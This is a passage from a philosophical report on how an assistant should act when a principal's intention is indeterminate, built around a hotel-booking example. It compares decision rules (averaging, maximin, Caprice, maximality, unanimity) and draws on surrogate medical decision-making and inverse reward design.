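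Isaac Levi, who argued for such sets from 1974 on, insisted that they can represent two different things. His *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985) borrows the image of a black box. On one interpretation, the box holds exactly one probability function, and the set contains our guesses about which one it is. On the other, the box holds several functions, and the person may use any of them to calculate expected values. Someone can be in the second state without being confused about their own mind, because they have made "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence doesn't justify an exact number. These two interpretations correspond to the two versions of Nadia's story.

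Values can be imprecise too. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich describes a college graduate considering medical school who has no exact value for life as a physician. More reflection may not supply one, because it can't replace experience the graduate lacks. Nadia may be in a similar position, because she has only ever called a room quiet when it had both little noise and few people. Weirich adds that the graduate's attitude is itself determinate, and only the number representing it is indeterminate.

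Levi therefore describes a person by a set of utility functions as well as a set of probability functions, and allows any member of one set to combine with any member of the other. Williams instead gives each sharpening its own pair of one probability function and one utility function. The pairs seem better for an assistant, because free mixing would let it combine the belief from S that Nadia wants little noise with the values in column F, which neither reading supports.

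Each pair can contain ordinary uncertainty. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the soundproofing in Silent works, and that without it the room is worth 0 on S. Silent is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on S and still 0 on F. Everyone agrees that the assistant should average over this ordinary probability, but the rules differ on whether it should also average the 8 and the 0.

Williams's coin example separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the word "hails" is indeterminate between heads and tails. How confident should the assistant be that a coin has landed, or will land, hails?

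| What the assistant knows | If "hails" means heads | If "hails" means tails |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair and nobody has tossed it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The coin is bent and lands heads 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The coin has landed heads | 1 | 0 |

The first row is like the fair coin that chooses between Silent and Secluded: there is plenty of uncertainty, but the probability is the same on every reading. In the last row, the assistant knows everything about the coin, yet the probabilities on the different readings are as far apart as they can be. An interval of probabilities can therefore be narrow when a claim is indeterminate, and a wide interval doesn't mean that the assistant is missing information.

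### Running the rules on Nadia's table

*Averaging* means weighting each reading and choosing the option with the highest weighted value. With equal weights, the calculation is the same as for an unknown intention, and Middling again has the highest value, 7 against 5.

*Maximin* picks the option whose worst case is best. Silent and Secluded can each be worth 0, booking nothing is worth −5, and Middling is worth 7 on both readings, so maximin also picks Middling. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, explains the rule as the best we can do in a game against nature, if nature chooses the probabilities to hurt us. Nobody is choosing Nadia's reading to hurt her assistant, so the rule needs some other support here, such as a general wish to avoid bad results.

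Maximin can also choose an option that is not the best under any of the probabilities considered. In an example from Troffaes, a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 4 on heads, another pays 4 on tails, a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a fourth pays 2.35 either way. The second bet has the highest expected value if the chance of heads is below 2/5, the first if it is above 2/3, and the third in between. The fourth is never the best, but maximin selects it because the third bet's expected value could be as low as 0.28 × 3 + 0.72 × 2 = 2.28, and those of the first two could be lower still.

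Both rules also assume that the numbers in the two columns are on the same scale, which utility theory doesn't guarantee. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, much as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature unchanged. If we multiply column F by 10, the averages are 5 for Silent, 50 for Secluded and 38.5 for Middling, so averaging picks Secluded. If we keep the original column F and add 20 to the original column S, the worst cases are 0, 10 and 7, so maximin picks Secluded. A common scale is a reasonable assumption for a hotel booking, since both columns measure how well a room serves the same person. It would be harder to justify if the readings differed on what makes her life go well.

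*Caprice*, the rule that Williams discusses and that comes from Weatherson's *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, doesn't need a common scale, because it only asks which option is best within each column. It permits an option exactly when that option is best on at least one admissible reading. Silent is best on S and Secluded is best on F, so the assistant may book either. Middling comes second on both readings, and Caprice forbids it. It would still forbid Middling if the room were worth 9.9 on both readings. (This is a much more permissive rule than the unanimity rule, which requires every reading to endorse the act.)

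Williams accepts this result and illustrates it with a patient on the borderline between life and death. An expensive, excellent treatment is best if the patient is alive, no treatment is best if the patient is dead, and a cheap, mediocre treatment is also available. If the doctors merely don't know whether the patient is alive, the cheap treatment may be a sensible hedge. If it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, the cheap treatment isn't best on any sharpening, and on Williams's model the doctors must choose arbitrarily between the other two options.

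The prohibition on Middling depends on the assistant's ordinary uncertainty, though. If the assistant thinks there is less than a 0.4 probability that Nadia never settled, Middling has the highest expected value on both readings, and Caprice requires it. Doubt about the rooms can also lift the prohibition. If the soundproofing has less than a 70% chance of working, Silent is worth less than 7 on S, and Caprice permits Middling and Secluded but not Silent.

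In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) holds that rational people choose only *E-admissible* options, which are those that maximize expected utility according to at least one permissible probability and utility function. This rule is closely related to Caprice, but it is only the first test. If several options pass, a person may apply a second test, such as maximin, to those that remain. If S and F are the only readings, maximin doesn't help Nadia's assistant, because Silent and Secluded have the same worst case. If Silent comes with a breakfast worth 1, its worst case is 1 and Secluded's is 0, so maximin selects Silent with breakfast. Williams suggests that such tests may correspond to different ways of criticizing a permissible choice, so somebody who ignores the worst case might be reckless without doing anything impermissible.

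If Silent and Secluded are the only rooms available, averaging and maximin treat them as otherwise tied, so they recommend whichever one comes with breakfast. Caprice still permits either room, as we would expect for someone who is torn.

Caprice also has an odd consequence when the available rooms change. If another guest takes Secluded, Middling is the best room left on F, by 7 to 0, so the assistant may book it. The assistant may also book Middling if another guest takes Silent instead. Middling is therefore permissible when only one of the other rooms is available but impermissible when both are. Someone who ranks options on a single scale can never choose this way, because an option at least as good as each of the others is also a best option overall. Levi accepts the consequence. On this approach, choosing an option means that it is best on one permissible view, and doesn't commit the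 person to ranking it above the rest.

*Maximality* avoids the oddity by comparing options two at a time. It excludes an option only if a single alternative is better on every reading. It therefore excludes booking nothing, which is worth −5 on both readings, less than any room. Middling is worse than Silent on S but better on F, and better than Secluded on S but worse on F, so the assistant may book any of the three rooms. The rule also excludes a coin flip between Silent and Secluded, which is worth 5 on both readings, less than Middling.

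Rinard's *A decision theory for imprecise probabilities* (2015) applies supervaluationism to permissibility. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every function in the person's set, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible on none. If it is permissible on some functions but not others, it is indeterminate whether it is permissible. Middling is determinately impermissible, because there is a better room on each of Nadia's readings, S and F. It is indeterminate whether the assistant may book Silent, and likewise Secluded, but it is determinate that exactly one of the two is permissible.

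Rinard thinks people overlooked this theory because they assumed a decision theory must classify every act as permissible or impermissible. The theory rules out the same rooms as Caprice, but it doesn't make any room determinately fine for the assistant to book, whereas Caprice says that both Silent and Secluded are fine. The two theories are closer on one interpretation that Williams offers, on which a "permissible" act is one that isn't determinately irrational, much as a decriminalized act may still be against the law.

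The table shows what each rule implies for Nadia. The last column adds *blends*, readings that give some weight to noise and the rest to people. Every rule excludes booking nothing.

| Rule | If only S and F are admissible | If every blend is admissible too |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging at even odds | Middling | Middling |
| Maximin | Middling | Middling |
| Caprice | Silent or Secluded | Any of the three rooms |
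| Maximality | Any of the three rooms | Any of the three rooms |
| Rinard's theory | Silent and Secluded indeterminate, Middling impermissible | All three rooms indeterminate |

### Are there readings in between?

An option's value on a blend is the weighted average of its values in the two columns, with weight *w* on S. As calculated earlier, Middling is best whenever *w* lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Caprice permits Middling if at least one admissible blend is in that range.

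Levi's theory always includes the blends, because it requires the sets of probabilities and utilities to be *convex*, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members. Levi gives two versions of an example in which the probability of a hypothesis could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | Version 1: true | Version 1: false | Version 2: true | Version 2: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
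| First gamble | $55 | −$45 | $45 | −$55 |
| Second gamble | −$45 | $55 | −$55 | $45 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In version 1, refusing is never best, because both gambles are worth $5 at a probability of 0.5 and one of them is worth more at any other probability. In version 2, both gambles are worth −$5 at 0.5, and refusing is best from 0.45 to 0.55. Refusing is therefore E-admissible only in version 2, and only because the set includes probabilities near 0.5. If the set contained only 0 and 1, refusing would not be E-admissible in either version.

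Nadia's table is like version 2, because her compromise, Middling, is worth 7 and the other two rooms are worth only 5 at even weights. Levi's rule with blends therefore permits all three rooms. Maximin as a second test then selects Middling, whose worst case is 7, compared with 0 for the others. Two rules that look almost identical give opposite advice about Middling because they use different sets of readings.

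Levi uses the same example against maximality, which permits refusing in both versions because neither gamble is better than refusing at every probability. He argues that maximality ignores how much the person stands to gain or lose. In Nadia's case, it would permit Middling even if Middling were worth only 4, although at every weight at least one of Silent and Secluded would be worth 5 or more. The statistician Peter Walley, who defends maximality, thinks it reasonable to assume that people can choose random mixtures of their options. If so, a coin flip between Silent and Secluded is worth 5 on both readings, and maximality excludes a Middling worth 4. Levi replies that choices where every mixture is available are the exception. But an assistant that can generate a random number and book either room has almost every mixture available.

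Williams rejects blends when the spread comes from indeterminacy. Insisting on them would be "utterly ad hoc", Williams writes, however natural they may be for other kinds of uncertainty. This is because each pair in the set represents one way of settling what the facts leave open. Alpha is Omega on some sharpenings and not on others, but he is never half identical to Omega. So if Alpha is certain to enter the Cabinet, being half confident that he survives corresponds to no sharpening. Similarly, if the only question is whether Nadia's word means little noise or few people, the assistant can't add a third meaning just because it can calculate an average.

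This is a good reason not to add blends automatically, and it has support from outside the debate about indeterminacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that requiring convexity conflicts with judgments of independence. Suppose two committee members agree that two tosses of a bent coin don't affect each other, but one thinks each toss has a 0.9 chance of heads and the other thinks it is 0.1. An even blend of their opinions gives 0.5 for heads on each toss and 0.41 for two heads in a row. If the blend treated the tosses as independent, as both members do, the second figure would be 0.25.

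The set may still contain blends. A person could care equally about noise and people, so an even blend is a proper reading of Nadia's request, and whether it is admissible depends on how well it fits her. Someone who cared about both would dislike trains and a packed lobby, which in one respect matches her answers on the telephone better than S or F does. But we might expect that person to mention both concerns whichever one the assistant raised, and Nadia mentions only one at a time.

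Blends are much harder to exclude when Nadia's values are unsettled. If every weight on noise from 0.2 to 0.8 is admissible, then so is 0.5, and it would be strange to admit the ends of the range but not the middle. Caprice then permits Middling without any special assumption. It forbids Middling only when the alternatives are few and sharply different, as in the question of whether Alpha is Omega. If it is unclear whether any middle reading fits her well enough, it is also unclear whether Caprice permits Middling.

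Williams's arguments also don't establish that compromise is wrong in cases like Nadia's. Williams's stated aim is a model that would make sense of people who sometimes invest and sometimes refuse when they face the Cabinet, and the ban on compromise is a consequence of that model. The case for studying that pattern relies on the claim that identity is what matters in survival, and Williams is wary of extending it from personal identity to every kind of indeterminacy. A room worth 9.9 on both readings is a strong counterexample to any such extension. Booking Silent instead would gain Nadia 0.1 on one reading and lose her 9.9 on the other. It is hard to believe that an assistant *must* run that risk to respect her intention, particularly as a guest might be glad of Middling.

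### Where could the weights come from?

An assistant can justify Middling without blends by averaging over the readings S and F, but it then needs weights for them. Epistemicists hold that there is a hidden fact about which reading is right, so they can use the probability that each reading is right as its weight, while others need another source for the weights.

One possible source of weights is the degree of truth of "Nadia wants little noise", the share of admissible readings on which it is true. Williams uses these shares in a decision rule, but as the chances of acting on one sharpening or another, not as weights in an average. Used as weights, they depend heavily on how the assistant counts readings. With S and F alone, each gets 1/2. If the assistant divides S into little noise at night, little noise by day and little noise at any hour, and leaves F whole, three of the four readings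 favour Silent. With equal weight on each reading, Silent is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and Middling is worth 7, so the assistant books Silent because it described one side in more detail.

A continuous range causes the same trouble. Spreading the weights evenly over *w* from 0.2 to 0.8 gives an average *w* of 0.5. If we instead describe the range by the ratio of noise to people, which runs from 1/4 to 4, spreading the weights evenly over that ratio gives an average *w* of about 0.63. Middling wins both times, since any average between 0.3 and 0.7 favours it. The assistant may therefore not need exact weights, if every way of counting that it takes seriously gives an average inside that interval.

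Weights might also be second-order probabilities, which measure how likely each reading is to be the correct one. But a probability has to be the probability that something is true. Levi raises a related issue about someone undecided between the probability judgments of two people, George and Tony. George's judgment is neither true nor false, although it is true or false that he holds it. A higher-order probability that his judgment is correct would therefore have no fact to be about. The same seems to hold for "S is the correct reading" if nothing makes S correct.

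The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a practical objection. A weighted average of the set's members is one ordinary probability function, and if the person uses that function to decide, the set plays no further part. The averaged function can't explain the choices in Ellsberg's problem, and it leaves no two options incomparable. Averaging over readings has the same effect. Each of Nadia's rooms gets a single score, and breakfast settles the choice between Silent and Secluded. So an assistant that averages will book the same room as it would if it thought she had settled on something and it had no idea what.

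It may nonetheless treat the weights as a policy about how much each reading counts, much as a committee might give its members equal votes without believing that each is equally likely to be right. If the weights were probabilities, a remark to a colleague about trains last week could change them, so it would be worth looking for one. Policy weights don't estimate anything, so there is no such evidence to look for. They also avoid the objection about truth, since a policy can be fair or unfair without being true.

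A policy still needs a justification. Fairness to S and F is an odd reason to weight them equally, even though nothing about Nadia favours either, because a reading can't suffer if the assistant ignores it. The better argument is probably that Middling is worth at least 7 to Nadia whichever way she might complete her plan, and that an assistant that makes many such bookings for people will seldom leave any of them with a room worth 0. This argument rests on the likely results for her and others, so it would support Middling even if the assistant thought that her intention, strictly interpreted, called for one of the other two rooms.

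## Should an assistant act only where all readings agree?

Caprice lets Nadia's assistant book Silent, although Silent is the worst of the three rooms on reading F (few people). Someone who thinks an assistant shouldn't decide for Nadia which kind of quiet she wants may prefer the unanimity rule, which permits an act only if every admissible reading endorses it. How strict the rule is depends on what counts as endorsement.

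### Three strengths of agreement

The *best-on-all* version requires an act to be the best available on every reading. The *better-than-nothing* version requires that, on every reading, the act be better than not acting. The *no-veto* version requires only that there be no reading on which Nadia would have forbidden the act. On both S and F, she would have forbidden emptying her savings to pay for the room.

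| Version | Silent | Secluded | Middling | What Nadia gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-on-all | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | No room, worth −5 on both readings |
| Better-than-nothing | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | A room worth at least 0 on both readings |
| No-veto | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | A room worth at least 0 on both readings |

Best-on-all leaves Nadia without a room, although any of the three rooms would be better for her than none on both S and F. Booking nothing isn't best on either reading, so it fails the same test, and it happens only because the rule doesn't allow booking any of the rooms.

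The other two versions agree about Nadia's rooms but can differ in other cases. Suppose a fourth hotel has a soundproof room and is hosting a fan convention, so the room is worth 10 on S and −8 on F. Nadia never forbade such a room, so no-veto permits it. Better-than-nothing forbids it, because on F she would rather stay at home. No-veto also depends on how little a room must be worth for a reading to rule it out. If the threshold is 5, no-veto permits only Middling, and if it is 8, no-veto permits no room.

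Better-than-nothing seems the most useful of the three, but it only screens options, so the assistant still needs another rule for choosing among the acts that pass. It would let the assistant book the dormitory above the nightclub if that were worth −4 on both readings. It resembles maximality, except that it compares each act only with doing nothing.

### Acting on the common core

Even when the readings don't all agree on a room, they may agree on other parts of the task. S and F both require the nights of the conference, and if Nadia's employer pays up to $200 a night, both require a room within that budget. The assistant can fix the nights and the budget, rule out the dormitory, check the prices of the three rooms, and leave the kind of quiet open. If the hotels allow free cancellation, it can probably also hold both Silent and Secluded for a few hours, which keeps a room worth 10 available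 on either reading.

How much an assistant can do by acting only where all readings agree depends on the task. If it is translating a long contract with one indeterminate phrase, it can finish nearly all of the translation and flag the phrase. It can do much less with Nadia's booking, because it is determinate that she wants a room but not which one, and the assistant can't book a room with only a date and a price.

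A step that seems acceptable on every reading can still favour one of them. If Silent costs $150 and Secluded costs $160, an assistant that rounds the budget down to $150 to be safe rules out Secluded, and so chooses little noise for her. The assistant therefore has to check how each step affects the remaining options, as well as whether the step sounds uncontroversial.

### The spoon and the fork

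The main argument for requiring all readings to agree is that it keeps the assistant from imposing a contested reading on the principal. Williams points out that a critic who takes no side on an indeterminate question can't condemn an act that is wrong under only some ways of settling the question, since that would mean taking a side. If every reading endorses an act, critics who do take a side can't condemn it either.

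This matters most when the assistant can't undo the act. Suppose Nadia asks it to delete her old drafts, and it is indeterminate whether last year's count as old. Deleting only the drafts that are old on every reading leaves her a little less free disk space, while deleting the others too would, on one reading, destroy work she wants to keep. According to a principle Williams mentions, if it is wrong to bring something about, it is also wrong to make it indeterminate whether that thing has happened. This would make such caution a duty. Williams doesn't assess the principle in detail, and it would be very demanding in the many cases where every option is borderline in some way.

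Williams's bower bird example supports preferring acts that all readings agree on. You have promised to bring the bird something blue, and you have a blue plastic spoon and a greenish-bluish plastic fork. The spoon determinately keeps the promise, but it is indeterminate whether the fork does. Surely you should bring the spoon. Best-on-all requires this, because the fork is no better than the spoon on any reading and worse on one. Caprice also permits the fork, because it ties for best on the reading that counts it as blue.

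In a footnote, Williams replaces the spoon with a knife that is clearly red. You should surely then bring the fork, which might count as blue. But a rule that permits only acts that determinately keep the promise forbids bringing either one. Williams objects to any theory with this result, because the theory is supposed to give advice that people can follow. If those are the only options, people can follow "do either" but not "do neither."

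The two cases suggest that agreement between readings is more useful for comparing options than as a test each option must pass. The spoon is at least as good as the fork on every reading and better on one, and the fork compares with the knife in the same way. This comparison settles both cases but doesn't help with Nadia's rooms, since each room beats the others on some readings but loses on different ones.

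Williams discusses two other ways to get both cases right. One uses degrees of truth and selects the option for which "this is permissible" is most nearly true, so the spoon beats the fork and the fork beats the knife. However, Williams notes that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty, which selects the act most likely to be right, is famously wrong. Middling shows why, since this rule, like Caprice, would reject it even if it were nearly the best room on both readings.

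Williams's preferred explanation is that bringing the fork instead of the spoon is permissible but unreliable. Someone who brings the fork must arbitrarily judge that it is blue, and could as easily have judged otherwise. The unreliability is a fault in the agent rather than the act, just as a coffee machine can be unreliable even when it makes a good cup. A moral agent therefore brings the spoon if there is one, and otherwise brings the fork with some discomfort. On this view, agreement among the readings is a strong reason to prefer an act, but an assistant may still act without it.

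Better-than-nothing also ignores how much is at stake on each reading, which makes it a poor guide when the stakes are lopsided. Williams's bird can peck right to make one clearly blue object, or left to make two borderline ones of the same shade, which are either both blue or both not. The rule permits only pecking right, since on one reading pecking left adds no blue objects. It would give the same answer if pecking left made ten borderline objects, although the bird would then give up nine blue objects on one reading to avoid losing one on the other.

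### How agreement runs out

An act is less likely to fit every reading of a request as the number of readings grows. If an act had an independent 90% chance of fitting each reading, it would fit all of them about 35% of the time with ten readings and about 12% of the time with twenty. The actual decline is slower, because the admissible readings of one request usually have a lot in common.

Better-than-nothing can fail even when some booking is better than none on every reading. Suppose the assistant adds three readings to S and F. On T, the reading from earlier, Nadia refuses any compromise and Middling is worth −6. On the second, she can't stand crowds and Silent is worth −6. On the third, she can't stand trains and Secluded is worth −6. On each of these readings, one room is worse than nothing, but at least one other is better. Every room is now worse than nothing on some reading, so the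 assistant books nothing, which isn't the best option on any reading.

Under this rule, a far-fetched reading can block an action just as a sensible one can. If the assistant admits a reading on which Nadia prefers more noise to less, that reading alone blocks all three rooms. A supporter of the rule can answer that charitable interpretation excludes it. This is a good answer, but it means the rule is only as sensible as the list of readings, and an assistant that adds doubtful ones to be safe will do less and less for her.

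When readings of Nadia's intention disagree, an assistant can often ask her. When it can't, the case for acting only where all readings agree depends entirely on whether doing nothing is a reasonable fallback.

### When doing nothing is also a choice

Many medical decisions arise when nobody can ask the patient what they want. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of how well older people know their partners' end-of-life wishes, notes that most deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Very few of these patients can take part in that decision, so it usually falls to a surrogate, often a relative.

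Most American courts tell the surrogate to make the decision the patient would have made if able to decide, which is called the *substituted judgment standard*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the standard into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that the surrogate ought to choose the same. Under English law, by contrast, a decision-maker must consider the patient's wishes and values but decide by the patient's best interests, according to a judge quoted in *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and best Interests*.

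Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that the question of what the patient would have chosen is "indeterminate in content". The surrogate has to imagine the patient as competent, but the question doesn't specify how competent, or in what mood and circumstances. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* describes the ways of filling in these details that they consider and the problems with each.

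- The surrogate could imagine the patient at the last moment of competence, but many people lose their abilities gradually and decide badly near the end.
- The surrogate could imagine the patient at the height of their powers, but there seems to be no principled reason to prefer that time of life to a later one.
- The surrogate could ask what would have been characteristic of the patient, but somebody who was mildly depressed for most of their life might characteristically not have decided at all.
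- The surrogate could imagine an idealized patient, but such a person never existed, and it is unclear how following that person's choice would respect the real one.

*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* illustrates the problem through the case of Phil, a retired philosopher who lived for his work and family. Late in life he developed anxiety and panic attacks and avoided even small decisions. A stroke has left him permanently unconscious and on a respirator. The younger Phil would probably have refused the respirator, but the anxious Phil would probably have found refusing too daunting.

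Strictly, this is a gap in the standard, which a legislature could close by telling surrogates to imagine the patient at 50. That would settle what surrogates must do, but it would not show that Phil's choice at 50 was more truly his own. If nothing about Phil favours one set of conditions, there is no fact about what he would have decided, and his two answers are like Nadia's two readings.

The unanimity rule can't settle this case until we decide what counts as not acting. If not acting means leaving the respirator on, better-than-nothing forbids the doctors to turn it off, since the anxious Phil would have kept it on. If not acting means giving no treatment that Phil hasn't agreed to, the same rule forbids them to continue, since the younger Phil would have refused, even though the facts and the readings haven't changed. *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström 2007) reports that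 American courts have required "clear and convincing evidence" of what a patient would have decided. That requirement has a similar effect, because when the evidence is too thin to meet it, the outcome depends on what the court does by default.

*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* proposes that Phil's daughter should ask what she would decide if she had his values but deliberated in her own way. She imagines caring about family and the life of the mind as he did, and has the respirator turned off. This is probably a decent answer, but two daughters could adopt the same values and weigh them differently, so the answer depends partly on the daughter.

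Nadia's case is less grave but has the same structure. If the assistant books nothing, she loses the room, and on both readings she would blame the assistant for it. Other tasks do have a neutral option, such as leaving a file where it is until she returns, and the unanimity rule is much easier to defend for those.

### How often do surrogates get it right?

Researchers usually test surrogates by asking patients whether they would want a certain treatment in a certain condition, then asking their surrogates to predict the answers. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review in which surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and earlier conversations about treatment did not significantly help. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*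 reports a median agreement of 71% across studies, with a range from 33% to 100%. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which seems inconsistent with these figures if the choice is between yes and no. The same paper reports that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, so surrogates may sometimes be wrong because the patient had no stable answer to predict.

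Broström argues that these studies can't show that surrogates fail the substituted judgment standard, because a healthy person who fills in a questionnaire may not have thought hard or known the relevant facts. The standard, properly completed, should ask what the patient would have decided if well informed and free from other people's influence, and a surrogate's judgment might match that decision better than the patient's own quick answer does. But if the questionnaire is the wrong target, matching every answer wouldn't show much about whether a surrogate meets the standard either.

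In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model that would predict an incapacitated patient's wishes from the survey answers of similar people. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first such model to use machine learning, with data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report that the model's accuracy reached 70.6%, about the same as the median for human surrogates.

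Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, had already suggested going further and training a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and records. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, rejects the idea, partly because the wording and politeness of a prompt can change what such a model predicts. In Nadia's case, an answer that shifted with the wording was some evidence that she had no settled intention. A shifting prediction about Phil is much weaker evidence, because the instability may come from the model.

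*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani 2026) poses a dilemma for personalized predictors. If the patient's records contain statements that bear on the decision, the family can read them with their dates and contexts, which a model loses when it blends them into a prediction. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model falls back on what people in general prefer and presents the result in the patient's voice. Marchegiani would use AI to find the relevant statements and show them word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment. This suits an indeterminate case better than a prediction does, because Phil's daughter would see that his statements conflict, though it doesn't tell her what to do about the conflict.

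Earp and colleagues reply mostly by comparing the predictors with relatives. Nobody can check a prediction against the patient, and even a patient who recovers may have changed, but the same holds for relatives' predictions. So they want to compare how well the predictors and relatives do on hypothetical cases. They also cite a study that interviewed 1,052 people and built a language-model simulation of each. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

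The comparison is fair if there is an answer to predict. If there isn't, more data won't produce one, and a predictor that must give one answer will choose a reading without anyone noticing. Earp and colleagues come close to this issue in their reply to Schwan, who asked what the predictor should aim at. They want it to find the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have refused it out of a morbid fear of needles. This is sensible, but it favors one of the conditions that Broström and colleagues listed, and no accuracy score could show that that condition is the correct one.

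### Planning for the worst reward function

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) builds a related kind of caution into robots. Designers write a reward function with certain environments in mind, and it may go wrong in others. The method therefore treats the written function as evidence about the one the designer intended, and gives each candidate a probability. It then looks for a plan that does well even under the candidate that scores it lowest, because averaging the candidates would reduce them to a single function and ignore the uncertainty.

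A planner can take the worst case over the whole stay or over each night separately. Suppose Middling is no longer available and Nadia needs two nights. Two nights in Silent are worth 20 on S and 0 on F, while one night in each hotel is worth 10 on both, so a planner that considers the whole stay has her change hotels mid-conference. If it takes the worst case for each night separately, every room is worth 0 at worst, so it has no reason to prefer any plan. The night-by-night calculation is easier because standard planning methods add up rewards one step at a time, but it allows the reading to change from night to night.

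*Inverse Reward Design* also warns that worst-case planning depends on how the designer encodes the features of the world. Adding 20 to column S earlier changed maximin's choice in the same way. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions another approach, which compares each outcome with a fixed baseline. With booking nothing as the baseline, the worst-case gain of a room is the smaller of its two gains over −5:

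Silent: min(15, 5) = 5; Secluded: min(5, 15) = 5; Middling: min(12, 12) = 12.

Middling has the largest worst-case gain. Better-than-nothing requires only that the worst-case gain be above zero, and all three rooms meet that requirement. Adding a constant to either column leaves the gains unchanged. Multiplying column F by 10 changes the worst-case gains to 15, 5 and 12, so a planner that maximizes them would book Silent, but all three are still positive. An assistant that only checks whether a room beats the baseline on every reading therefore doesn't need a common scale for S and F, which is an advantage over worst-case planning. It does need a baseline, and Phil's case showed how much can depend on which baseline is used.

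These methods treat the set of reward functions as representing uncertainty about which one is correct, and they lose some advantages if it represents indeterminacy instead. One advantage is that unlikely candidates hardly matter. If the planner draws a random sample of 100 candidates and the reading on which Nadia hates silence has a probability of 1 in 10,000, that reading will appear in only about 1% of samples. The readings of an indeterminate intention have no such probabilities, so a far-fetched one either counts fully or doesn't count at all. The assistant then has to rely on its own judgment of which readings are admissible to exclude the far-fetched ones.

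When the intention exists but is unknown, the robot can also become less cautious over time. Each choice the designer makes is evidence about the intended function, so the set of plausible candidates shrinks. Evidence doesn't narrow down Nadia's two readings, so an assistant that plans for the worst one will be as cautious on her hundredth booking as on her first, unless she forms an intention.

The reason for caution also changes. A planner that doesn't know the intended reward function is cautious because it may have guessed wrong. If Nadia's intention is indeterminate, the assistant can't have guessed wrong about it, but she may still hate the packed lobby when she gets there. That risk is a sensible reason to avoid Silent. How she will feel is an ordinary unknown, which her reactions to past hotels could help predict.

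## When should an assistant ask?

Nadia's assistant could call her and ask which kind of quiet she wants. The drawbacks of calling are her time, the interruption and any risk from the delay, which together count as *c* points on the scale used for the rooms. The call is worth making if it improves the booking by more than *c*. The improvement depends on whether she had settled on reading S (little noise) or reading F (few people) before the call.

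### What an answer can reveal

Suppose she had settled on one of them, and the assistant thinks S and F equally likely. Her answer reveals which it is, the assistant books Silent or Secluded accordingly, and she gets a room worth 10. Without her answer, the best the assistant can do is Middling, so the comparison is

asking: 10 − *c*; not asking: 7,

and it should ask if *c* is below 3.

An answer is worth less if the assistant already has a good idea of what Nadia wants. If it thinks S is 90% likely, Silent has an expected value of 9 without a call, so asking is better only if *c* is below 1. Careless answers also make asking less valuable. If Nadia answers wrongly one time in ten, acting on her answer is worth 9 − *c*. If she answers wrongly three times in ten, it is worth 7 − *c*, which is no better than booking Middling even if *c* is 0.

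The assistant can often avoid the risk of waiting for an answer by first making a choice it can undo. Suppose there is a one in five chance that every room will be gone before Nadia replies, and the call has no other downside. Asking first is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, the same as booking Middling at once. But if Middling has free cancellation, the assistant can book it, ask, and switch if the other rooms are still available, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4.

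All of this assumes that Nadia's answer reveals what she already meant. Benavoli and colleagues describe a retailer deciding whether to refund a customer who complains of a defective product. The retailer can refund the customer at once, refuse, or have the product shipped back for inspection at a cost of 2. The product was already defective or sound, so inspecting it reveals which. But if Nadia hadn't settled on either kind of quiet, calling her can't reveal which one she meant.

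In that version, suppose Nadia is equally likely to give either answer, because her answer depends on how the assistant happens to phrase the question. The call then has a half chance of leading to Silent and a half chance of leading to Secluded. Silent is worth 10 and Secluded is worth 0 on reading S, and these values are reversed on F. Asking is therefore worth 5 − *c* on both readings, while Middling is worth 7 on both. On this way of counting, asking is worse than Middling on both readings even if *c* is zero, because it amounts to choosing between Silent and Secluded at random.

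The assistant usually won't know which version it is in. Let *u* again be the probability that she never settled. Judged by the original readings, asking is worth

10(1 − *u*) + 5*u* − *c* = 10 − 5*u* − *c*

on both S and F. If *u* is 0.2, this comes to 9 − *c*. Middling is still worth 7, and neither Silent nor Secluded is worth more than 6 on either reading. Asking is then the best option on both readings as long as *c* is below 2, so even Caprice requires it. If *u* is above 0.6, asking is worth less than Middling at any cost. An assistant therefore needs to worry about pointless questions only if it is fairly confident that the principal has no settled intention.

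### When the answer forms an intention

The figure of 5 − *c* seems too low. If Nadia says she wants little noise and the assistant books Silent, it would be odd to value the room at 0 because it fails reading F, which no longer fits her. It seems better to judge the room by her intention after the call. She then gets a room worth 10 whichever answer she gives, so asking is worth 10 − *c*.

The table applies the decision rules to this second way of counting. The calculation extends Nadia's example and is original to this report.

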